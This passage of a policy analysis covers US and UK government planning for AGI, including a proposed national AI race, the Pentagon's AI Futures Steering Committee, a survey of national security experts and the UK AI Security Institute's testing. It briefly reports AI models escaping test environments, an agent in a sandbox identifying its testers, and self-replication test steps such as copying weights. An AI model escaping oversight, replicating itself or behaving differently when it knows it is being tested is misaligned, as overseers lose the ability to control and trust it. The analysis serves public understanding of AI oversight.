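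*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which criticises the race, gives a fuller account of how a lead might grow. It describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a country that began three months before its rival would gain two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. According to the paper, such an advantage might last for years or indefinitely, and might produce ways to find hidden nuclear submarines or stop incoming missiles.

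But leads in software are hard to keep. Even with help from spies, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could test an atomic bomb, four years after the United States did. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, needs only the chips to run it. According to RAND research cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, companies may need the government's help to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Rivals can also catch up without stealing, as the Chinese company DeepSeek nearly did in January 2025 with its R1 model, despite American controls on chip exports.

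A defender of the race could reply that a short lead is enough if the leader uses it. That may be true of hacking, which needs no new factories, but if an AI designed a missile shield, someone would still have to build the interceptors. The reply also changes the proposal, because to make a brief advantage permanent, the United States would have to stop other countries from completing their own systems, by force if necessary. That is a much bigger commitment than a research programme, and the commission did not mention it.

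### Is China running the same race?

By March 2026 the USCC's own staff were describing Chinese strategy quite differently from Helberg. Luong wrote that China's "general AI" meant broadly capable systems, valued for purposes such as factory productivity, and that its leaders expected to win through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" instead of a single breakthrough. Spending fits that account. Four American technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI infrastructure in 2025, while China's main cloud providers spent less than $40 billion by one estimate. (Another estimate put China's total at $98 billion.)

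Kuiken responded to the thin evidence by arguing that Americans should expect China to surprise them and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. This caution has some merit, but it would justify a crash programme in any important technology, whatever China was doing.

Luong supplies a better reason for concern by leaving open whether China prefers its approach or has merely adapted to a shortage of advanced chips. If it is short of chips, its leaders might chase AGI as soon as they could. They might also do so because Washington had announced a race, in which case the commission's claim would have come true partly because the commission made it. (What Chinese leaders have said about their aims is a subject of its own.)

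### Would a state programme be faster?

Hendrycks and colleagues put the cost of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy, about $30 trillion, would be $120 billion, or roughly a third of what those four companies spent in 2025. Unlike the physicists of 1942, who had only the government to pay for a bomb, AI companies have investors and customers who will pay for much of the development of AGI.

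The government could still offer things that companies struggle to buy. It could speed up permits for power plants, help keep spies out, and pool chips now split between competing laboratories. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the president compel companies to accept contracts and control the distribution of scarce supplies. Using those powers might in effect ban the largest training runs outside the state project, though lawyers dispute how far the powers go.

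Some of these advantages are smaller than they seem. A DX rating could put the programme at the front of an American chip designer's queue, but factories in Taiwan make nearly all the most advanced chips, and the rating would not make them produce more. Security would slow the work and exclude some researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a large fraction of the top researchers are Chinese nationals, many of whom would presumably have trouble getting clearance for a secret project aimed at China. Pooling the laboratories would also end the competition between them, which has probably sped up AI more than any official has. A state programme could plausibly get electricity and protection against theft faster, but the argument that it would speed up research is weak.

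### Would rivals allow it?

The commission assumed that China would try to win the race. Dan Hendrycks, Alexandr Wang and Schmidt think China might instead try to stop it, and they name the commission's plan as an example of what to avoid. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Schmidt's involvement is the most surprising of the three, because his own think tank had asked for moonshots only two months earlier.

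"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that an American AGI project is a mortal threat to a rival whichever way it turns out. If it succeeds, the United States can dictate terms, and if the Americans lose control of the AI, everyone is in danger. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than wait, perhaps first with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In its view, the standoff already exists because AI projects are easy to sabotage. It proposes that governments make the standoff more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres far from cities.

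They describe the commission's plan as a compound in the desert, visible to satellites, with the stated goal of a "strategic monopoly". The commission proposed neither a compound nor a monopoly. But it did use the word "racing" and defined AGI as machines better than the best human minds, so the difference might not reassure a Chinese planner.

The historical evidence for the prediction of sabotage is mixed. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm did damage Iran's nuclear facilities, but Iran, unlike the United States, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. An open strike on an American data centre is therefore unlikely. Covert hacking is much more plausible, though it would probably delay a project rather than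 end it. Companies' data centres face the same danger, and a state programme might defend them better. But a state programme would also declare an intention to win, which gives rivals a stronger reason to act.

### Could the winner control it?

When Axios asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and added that there were "definitely risks along the way". Most people in Washington would share that preference, but it has no bearing on whether either government could control AGI.

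Hendrycks and colleagues think that if an intelligence recursion starts at full speed, even with today's best safeguards, losing control is "highly likely and the default". They recall that before the first atomic test, some physicists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the danger below that. Officials who feared losing an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

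A good answer to this, which the commission did not give, is that a single national project with a secure lead could pause to test a worrying model, which companies in a close race cannot easily do. Racing might then be the safest course, provided the leader was willing to slow down and take precautions.

After interviewing experts, Hastings-Woodhouse set out what that would require, but took no position on whether the government should centralise AGI. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which the intelligence agencies set up in 1959. Within a year, CRITIC had cut the time critical news took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Either the staff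 or the leadership could order an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, could refuse permission to train the next model. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

The design also includes a unit to follow rivals' progress and prepare for events such as the theft of a model or a threat of attack. Another unit would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI, in case the project's leaders concluded that nobody could build AGI safely. The board would also limit how much of the research the AI systems themselves could do, which addresses the recursion that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

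The commission's recommendation has none of these features. Congress could have added them, but they fit poorly with a programme whose legal purpose is to race. A director who paused for six months would be failing at the job the law described, and would have to explain to legislators why China should be allowed to catch up. The claim that the winner can control AGI is the weakest of the five, because nobody has shown how to control it and the people asking for the race did not say how they would find out.

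### The bomb as a model

The comparison with the Manhattan Project fits in several ways. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and both depend on a scarce material, uranium for the bomb and advanced chips for AGI, that governments can track and withhold. Companies did much of the work on the bomb under contract, as Kuiken wanted for AGI. The project also began from fear of a rival whose progress nobody could see. But the Americans continued after Allied investigators had found, by late 1944, that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which supports the commission's critics more than the commission.

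The analogy to the Manhattan Project fails first on secrecy. The project was hidden from the public and from Germany, while the commission announced its race in a published report. The physicists also had a definite goal, and they could confirm they had reached it by detonating a bomb. Officials could argue for years over whether they had reached AGI, and both sides could cite the commission's double definition.

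The largest difference is that AGI, unlike a bomb, could have abilities its designers did not give it. Physicists could use known laws to calculate the chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but no comparable calculation exists for a machine more capable than the people testing it. Kuiken's other comparison, the Apollo programme, is less alarming because a moon landing did not threaten the Soviet Union's survival, but that also makes it a poor guide to how China would respond.

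### What became of the recommendation

In February 2025 Axios reported that commissioners were taking the report to legislators and officials. As far as the public record shows, Congress had neither created nor funded the programme by late 2026. In December 2025 it ordered the creation of a planning committee, a much smaller undertaking. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an order in which he compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research, not to build AGI.

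The commission itself moved on to other subjects. None of the 12 chapters in the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has AI in its title, and the introduction groups AI with quantum computing as an "over-the-horizon" technology. But the race did feature in planning exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises that RAND ran on a scenario called "Two Moonshots", in which participants work through a national crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor.

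## How the Pentagon came to plan for AGI and superintelligence

Congress never funded the USCC's crash programme, but in 2025 it took the cheaper step of requiring the Pentagon's senior officials to study AGI and report on it. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota introduced a bill for this purpose on 31 July. A revised version became law on 18 December as Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

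### From the Rounds bill to Section 1535

Rounds's Senate bill, *S. 2604* (2025), would have given the defence secretary until 1 April 2026 to establish an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It defined AGI and distinguished it from narrow AI. Kraus observes that most federal AI legislation passed since ChatGPT's release has been part of the annual defence act, and the requirement for a steering committee became law the same way.

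Legislators changed the text considerably before it became law. The table compares the bill with the enacted text, as reproduced in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| | Rounds bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks | None |
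| Policy on future systems | None | A "proactive" policy for systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI |
| Strategy for adopting | AGI | "Advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to keep appropriate human decision making "to the extent practical" |
| Resources | New funding methods, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | A broad estimate of the money, staff and infrastructure needed |
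| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Both texts have the same members, require a public report by 31 January 2027 and end the committee on 31 December 2027.

The bill treated AGI largely as something to acquire. Its references to purchase commitments and public-private partnerships resemble the USCC's plan to pay companies through multiyear contracts. Congress removed those references and expanded the committee's work on control. The committee must now assess whether people could override AI systems and how commanders would maintain oversight of operations that rely on them. The law does not mention loss of control, and the phrase "to the extent practical" allows the Pentagon to decide that human decisions take too long. Still, the law makes named officials responsible for assessing whether people could stop an AI system, which neither JASON nor the USCC had proposed.

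Two of the committee's six duties are to assess how adversaries might use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and to develop ways to defend against them. Another is to forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI. The law lists technologies ranging from frontier models and AI agents to cognitive science and neuromorphic computing, which imitates the brain's circuits. DARPA's BICA programme had also looked to brain science as a route to AGI. The White House council had recommended monitoring progress toward general AI in 2016, and Section 1535 set a deadline for a similar task.

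The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The law also names the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. These 13 officials control much of the department's money, equipment and research, so they could act on their own findings. The law does not name the under secretary for policy, who must normally approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon develops it, but the defence secretary may add members.

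### An undefined AGI

The enacted text defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. DefenseScoop's article on the compromise bill, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*, used IBM's definition, under which AGI matches or exceeds people at "any task". That is a much higher standard than Rounds's "most cognitive tasks".

The gap does less harm here than in a licensing law, because nothing in Section 1535 depends on whether a particular machine counts as AGI, and the committee has to plan either way. But a committee that wanted less work could choose a strict definition, conclude that AGI was far off, and write most of its report about chatbots. The law makes this easier by requiring an adoption strategy that covers "general purpose" AI, which the Pentagon already uses widely.

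The first duty is a partial safeguard, because it covers systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, whatever they are called. But that standard changes as new models are released. By late 2026 companies had released models that would have met the description when the law passed, so a policy written for future systems can end up applying to existing ones between two quarterly meetings.

Section 1533 of the same act orders a separate team to build a framework for assessing the AI the department already has. The framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments in January 2028. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the law's AI provisions, points out that the framework covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research. The most powerful systems might have very few users, so the steering committee is probably the only body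 with a clear duty under the act to think about them before they are widely used.

### Whether the committee exists

The Pentagon has not announced whether it met the 1 April 2026 deadline. As of 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence that the committee existed or had met, and none appears to have emerged by early December. The law does not require the department to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the committee may be meeting privately. Section 1533 is stricter, requiring its team to brief Congress within 30 days of each important milestone.

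On 3 March, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days. His letter is printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). He suggested six areas of study, all of which involved China and none of which covered the danger that American systems might escape American control. Several were questions that the USCC had skipped when it called for a race: what Chinese leaders thought of AGI, whether self-improving AI could give one side an enduring lead, and how the United States would detect a secret Chinese project. Banks also suggested that the committee tell the intelligence agencies what to look for, which might begin to fill the gap in their public assessments.

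Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, whose post makes him a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee on 14 May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes how the department was using the AI it already had, and mentions neither the committee nor AGI. It reports that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial models, had 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. In Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, AI-enabled systems had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting times "from days into seconds".

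Stanley also described plans for computing centres of 100 megawatts or more, on federal land, to train the "largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. This was an obvious point at which to mention the committee, because infrastructure for future AI is one of the subjects Congress assigned to it. Stanley's silence in a single hearing is weak evidence that the committee didn't exist, but it suggests that planning for AGI was not a priority Stanley wanted to advertise.

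Basumallik and colleagues think that such committees can work, and cite earlier ones that prompted the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems. But they say this one could fail because it has no staff or budget of its own and might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Its busy members could also send subordinates, who might write something that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later. The Pentagon has struggled to staff similar work before. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that congressional auditors found the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

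Section 1535 is at step 3 of the priority scale because it is a binding law that assigns responsibility for AGI and sets a deadline. That rating reflects what Congress ordered, and until the report appears, nobody outside the department can tell whether the Pentagon's own conduct has reached the same step. DARPA's BICA project was also at step 3. It had less authority behind it but had about $9.5 million to spend.

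In June 2026 Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" for the next defence act, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). It would have supplied much of what Section 1535 lacks. The Pentagon would have had to define several tiers of AGI, run war games on crises that AGI might cause, and write plans for responding with AI companies. At least half of the technical staff would have needed graduate training or equivalent experience. The amendment defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including biological weapons, hacking, persuasion and self-improvement. That definition would emphasise dangerous skills, and a machine could meet it without being able to do many ordinary jobs.

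Harrigan's amendment also included a more cautious version of the USCC's idea, directing the Pentagon to "assess the value" of a secure, centralised project to build AGI, including its chain of command, its defences against spies and its effects on other countries. Such an assessment should have come before the USCC's recommendation. The amendment was one member's proposal, so it did not bind anybody.

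### "Super intelligence" becomes the word for all AI

While the committee stayed out of sight, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", because the word "artificial" made it "sound fake and it is not fake". Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump had been asking his social media followers to choose a new name, and that "superior intelligence" had won at least one poll. He probably hoped that a better name would make AI more popular, since people were protesting against data centres and worrying about their jobs.

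In the same speech as the name change, Trump compared predictions that AI would kill everyone to a "hoax" and promised to encourage the technology instead of reining it in. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". In the older sense of the term, this means that the first country to build a superhuman machine will dominate the rest, but in the new sense it means only that AI is important. Walker could not establish whether Trump had the older concept in mind, and a foreign government would have to guess.

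A week later, he made the change official by signing the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on the same day that technology executives signed a separate accord with the government. The order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers as far as the law permits. According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the new term covers the same technologies as an existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers almost any machine that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, which made the draft due on 28 November.

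In October the Navy became one of the first armed services to require the new term, according to Simkins's *A 'super' rebrand* (2026). In November the Pentagon turned Stanley's organisation, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, into the Super Intelligence Office and moved its website to SI.mil. The department said existing programmes, contracts and partnerships would continue without interruption. Stanley said that "we have moved beyond experimental prototypes". Officials therefore seem to use the term to mean that military AI is mature and widely used, rather than that it outthinks people.

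Experts have objected mainly that the term "super intelligence" is inaccurate. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some called it more aspirational than accurate. The term fits the simplest systems least well. The fiscal 2026 defence act, for example, orders the armed services to try using AI to improve the maintenance of ground vehicles. Official language now puts software that predicts when a truck will need new brakes in the same category as a machine more intelligent than humans.

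The new name may help anyway. Officers and legislators who had never heard the word will now see it every day, and some will look up what it used to mean. A legislator could ask the head of a Super Intelligence Office what the plan for superintelligence is, and the head would be embarrassed to have no answer.

The opposite effect seems more likely. An analyst who wants to warn about machines far beyond human ability now has to explain that "super intelligence" here doesn't mean software that reads vehicle sensors. Anyone searching budgets for spending on superintelligence will find everything the government spends on AI. And officials can truthfully say that they have super intelligence under control, if they mean the systems already in service. In 2017 JASON found that each success in AI would shift the boundary with AGI, so no machine would ever count as AGI. The 2026 order creates the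 reverse problem by counting every AI system as super intelligence, which makes the term just as useless for telling officials that something has changed.

Military AI describes the order as replacing the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order cannot change Section 1535, where Congress used "artificial general intelligence", so that may now be the most precise official term left. This makes the lack of a definition more regrettable, since the government could have used the committee's report to distinguish the two ideas.

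The relabelling is at step 0 on the priority scale, even though it is an executive order with a deadline. The tasks it gives officials concern vocabulary, and it does not address superintelligence in the original sense.

### What people in national security expect

Official documents reveal little about what the people who work on these questions believe. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed them between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government or still did. The median respondent had ten years of government service.

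Most of them (63%) expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032, and 80% expected such systems by 2035. They expected superintelligence about five years later. In 2016, the White House council had said general AI was at least decades away.

The median respondent also saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. But respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Only one in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many must therefore have thought that people could lose control of AI without such a catastrophe, and some may have had fairly minor failures in mind.

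Among survey respondents who answered both questions, 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write elsewhere that most respondents think the risk already exceeds their threshold, which is a stronger claim, because the 61% includes anyone who gave the same number for both. The figure also does not show that 61% thought catastrophe likely. Only a quarter gave it a double-digit probability, so more than half of the 61% probably put the risk below 10% and would accept only the same or a lower risk. That is a reasonable position, and Arthur Compton, for whom the project is partly named, also set a very low limit before the first atomic test.

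The survey's main weakness is its sample. More than 93% of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and people who think AI will matter greatly are more likely to choose that work. The survey is therefore good evidence about the specialists who advise on AI, but poor evidence about the admirals and budget officials around them. It also combines current officials with former ones, who no longer make decisions. In the foreword, the institute's chief executive and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, describe the sample size as a guard against bias, but 111 is not a large sample, and even a larger one would not correct for unrepresentative respondents.

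The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey and was a partner in it, has a stake in the subject. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and alarming results help that campaign. But two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in such surveys and advised on the questions, and the four authors alone are responsible for the report's analysis. The funding is more a reason to examine closely how the questions defined "AGI-like" and "outside human control" than to suspect that anyone altered the answers.

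The survey closed before several companies and a British government institute disclosed, in late July and August 2026, that AI models had broken out of test environments and acted on real systems. This counts in the survey's favour, because respondents were not reacting to those disclosures. If it had been run a month later, it might well have produced higher figures.

Respondents saw large opportunities for AI in cyber defence and intelligence, as well as threats. Asked for the top threats, 72% included misuse by adversaries, which also dominates the intelligence agencies' assessments, and 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to machines. The military risk they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow. Two weeks after the survey opened, Stanley presented faster targeting to legislators as the main achievement of the war.

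Few respondents were confident that operators could detect an AI agent exceeding its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Of those surveyed, 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built and used, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible. Section 1535 assigns the question of human override to the steering committee, which must answer by 31 January 2027.

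## The United Kingdom: from long-range forecasts to testing for loss of control

The Pentagon's steering committee has until January 2027 to report on whether people could override advanced AI. A British government body has been testing AI models for related dangers since November 2023, and ministers named AGI as a risk in 2021. Both moves came from the civilian side of government, while the armed forces have mostly written about AI as equipment they need sooner. However, a Ministry of Defence forecast discussed machines with "genuine intelligence" as early as 2007.

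### The Ministry of Defence looks thirty years ahead

The Ministry of Defence's in-house think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, produced *Strategic Trends* (2007) to inform defence policy, but the report did not represent an official position. In a passage on cognitive science, the forecasters wrote that the "replication of genuine intelligence is possible before 2035". They linked this to mapping human brain functions, an approach DARPA had also taken with BICA, which it cancelled two months later.

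The centre defined "likely" as a probability above 60% and "possibly" as only above 10%. Its forecast was therefore cautious, but it put the chance of AGI higher than the White House council had in 2016, when the council called human-level AI very unlikely by about the same date.

The forecasters were more confident about weapons. They thought it likely that AI and robotics would together allow "the application of lethal force without human intervention", which would raise legal and ethical problems. They also expected criminals, terrorists and other opponents to exploit people's reliance on AI. They did not discuss in either passage what a genuinely intelligent machine might do against its owners' wishes.

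Later editions, renamed *Global Strategic Trends*, give more prominence to the social effects of AI. The Ministry of Defence published the sixth in 2018, again as the think tank's view and not government policy. City Security Magazine's *Global Strategic Trends for security* quotes a warning, apparently from that edition, that AI might disrupt jobs and that "rogue actors" could use it maliciously. American intelligence chiefs were listing much the same dangers at the time. The ministry's seventh edition (2024) looks ahead to 2055 and includes among its 22 trends that societies and economies will become more automated and more dependent on AI.

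Somewhat oddly, the boldest sentence about general intelligence comes from the 2007 edition, written when the technology was weakest and the forecasters had few working systems to write about. By 2024 they had plenty of real effects to describe. Growing dependence on AI is also related to loss of control, because a country that hands over enough decisions to AI may find it hard to take them back. A witness before a House of Commons committee made this connection, listing the transfer of "societal and economic processes" to AI among the more catastrophic risks.

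The 2007 edition belongs at step 1 of the priority scale because it mentions something close to AGI but recommends no follow-up.

### "Non-aligned" AGI in the 2021 strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy*, which the Office for AI published in September 2021, is mainly a plan for economic growth. It aims to make Britain an "AI superpower", and one of its examples of AI in defence is a system that might cut the Ministry of Defence's electricity bill by a quarter. But near the end it states that the government takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". "Non-aligned", more often called "misaligned", describes an AI whose goals differ from what people intend.

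The next paragraph covers current dangers such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. It then distinguishes "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself", two kinds of threat that American assessments often treated as one. Six months earlier, the US commission on AI had said general AI was decades away and written mostly about China.

Under the strategy, the Office for AI was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks across government and monitor progress more precisely. Central government would work with the "national security apparatus" to treat "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue". Officials were also to work with defence and security bodies and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.

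These promises were weak. Of the ten actions that end the chapter, the two on long-term and catastrophic risk come last and have no date or budget, while the first, a white paper on "pro-innovation" regulation, was due in early 2022. But the strategy gave a named office the job of assessing long-term risk, and the only such risk it mentioned was AGI. That is just enough to put the UK at step 3, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and four years before Congress gave the Pentagon a similar task.

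### The 2023 summit and its papers

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, made AI risk a subject for heads of government by holding an international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Newswav reported that Sunak conceded experts disagreed, but said there was a case that AI "may pose a risk on a scale like pandemics and nuclear war". The United States and China both joined the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

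Before the summit, the UK government published its own analysis of frontier models. In one paper, it noted a growing debate over whether and when AGI might arrive, then set the question aside, reasoning that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it. This sensibly avoided the problem of definition that Congress later left in Section 1535, since officials can test whether a model can hack a network without first agreeing on whether it is an AGI. But the government's reasoning left out the model's own tendencies, which also affect risk. Two equally capable models in the same job could differ in how often they ignore their instructions.

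The same paper suggested that spending on today's risks would probably help prepare for some future ones. The White House council had made the same argument in 2016 and concluded that fear of superintelligence should have little effect on policy. The British took the argument as a reason to do more, and set up an institute to test the models.

The government's scientists were more worried than its intelligence analysts. The scientists wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out that highly capable AI systems could pose an existential threat if people failed to control them. According to a companion assessment, which covered only the period to 2025 and included contributions from the intelligence agencies, generative AI was more likely to amplify existing dangers than to create wholly new ones. The two views could both be right, since they covered different periods, but the difference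 suggests that concern about AI itself started with scientists and ministers and reached the agencies later.

Quartz reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed at the summit to "deepen access" to their models. The summit was not meant to produce binding rules, and Sunak said Britain should not rush to regulate AI before understanding it.

### An institute to test the models

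The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced shortly before the summit, grew out of a taskforce the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security, alongside academic AI researchers. The institute sits in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It could therefore recruit from AI companies and publish much of its work, while its links to the security agencies gave it access to people who knew about weapons and hacking.

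The AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 in areas "critical to national security and public safety", according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Many of these tests concern misuse, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Tests for loss of control measure what a model could do without its operators' approval. One set, for example, breaks self-replication into steps such as obtaining computing power, copying the model's weights and staying in operation, and tests each one separately. A model probably could not spread on its own if it fails an essential step, but one that passes them all has the ability, even if it may never try.

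An experiment from April 2026 shows why such tests are hard to run. The AI Security Institute put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, on its own research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. It did not escape or cause any damage. But a model that knows who is testing it may behave better than it would elsewhere, which makes good behaviour in the sandbox weaker evidence of safety.

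The institute has also found rapid progress in hacking. In spring 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did significantly better than earlier models in multi-step simulated attacks. In December, according to a headline in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, OpenAI models beat the institute's hardest cybersecurity test. The result suggests that a model that escaped its operators' control would be harder to keep out of other systems than one from a year earlier. But nobody was defending the simulated network in the test, so the result does not show that the models could defeat an alert security team.

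### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would leave bias and freedom of speech to others. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would work more closely with defence scientists and with the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects the country's networks. (The US government renamed its own institute four months later.)

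The institute's later work suggests that it did not stop treating AI itself as dangerous when it changed its name. In 2026 its researchers were developing methods to understand when and why models act against their users' intentions. The new name had left room for doubt, because "security" usually implies an enemy and Kyle's examples were nearly all crimes or attacks by people. For AGI, the remit changed less than the new name implied. The change mattered more to people who had hoped the institute would look into unfair decisions by AI in hiring or policing.

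The name may have helped the institute. Ministers who want to be seen as favouring growth can defend a security budget more easily than a safety one, and intelligence agencies are used to working with bodies that have "security" in their titles. This is speculation, but it fits the institute's later prominence in government.

### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, gave his annual speech on threats to the country in October 2025. Most of it concerned terrorists and hostile states, as usual, but he said that MI5 also needed to think about future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human oversight and control. He stressed that he was not predicting a film plot and was broadly optimistic about technology. He argued that it would be reckless to ignore AI's potential to cause harm, even though it might never intend any.

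This was an unusual statement from a security service, whose work is to find people with hostile intentions. McCallum also described the danger much more clearly than the American assessment of March 2026 did. But he gave no evidence of a specific danger and announced no new unit or budget. He said only that MI5, GCHQ and the institute ought to be thinking about the problem already, which puts the speech at step 2.

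### What the armed forces wrote

The National AI Strategy had promised a separate defence document explaining how to "achieve and sustain technological advantage". The Ministry of Defence published this Defence AI Strategy in June 2022. It aimed mainly to get the armed forces using AI faster, with help from a new Defence AI Centre and closer ties to industry. A companion policy on ethics rejected weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", and left commanders and lawyers to work out how much involvement each context required.

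Three years later the Strategic Defence Review, led for the government by three outside reviewers, called for much greater use of AI and autonomy in conventional forces. One of its main projects was a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors to weapons so that forces could find and strike targets faster. The reviewers had in mind the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones had changed the fighting within months, and they saw the danger as having too little AI.

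AGI did come up in work the ministry paid for. In March 2024 its Defence AI and Autonomy Unit and the Foreign Office commissioned a short study from RAND Europe on the strategic effects of military AI. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* lists "potentially catastrophic safety and security risks" from any future AGI among its concerns. It recommends an action plan that would use diplomatic, economic and military tools to influence other countries. The study shows that some defence officials were willing to hear about AGI, but the ministry did not have to accept the conclusions, and the review that followed was about drones and targeting.

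The contrast arises because the ministries do different work. The science ministry deals with companies that build AI and sees what happens when a new model behaves strangely. The defence ministry buys AI for use against opponents who are buying it too, and its forces may lose if they wait for perfect control. The ministries also mean different things by control. For the armed forces, it mostly concerns a person's part in a particular attack. The institute asks whether anyone could correct the system at all. A drone could meet the armed forces' standard on every mission even if nobody could correct the model that plans those missions.

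### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, his team did not see AI as a priority in itself, Manthorpe reported that summer in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*. By September, Burnham was promising to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

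On 30 November he went further before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the heads of Parliament's committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his central principle: "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" built on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
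- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
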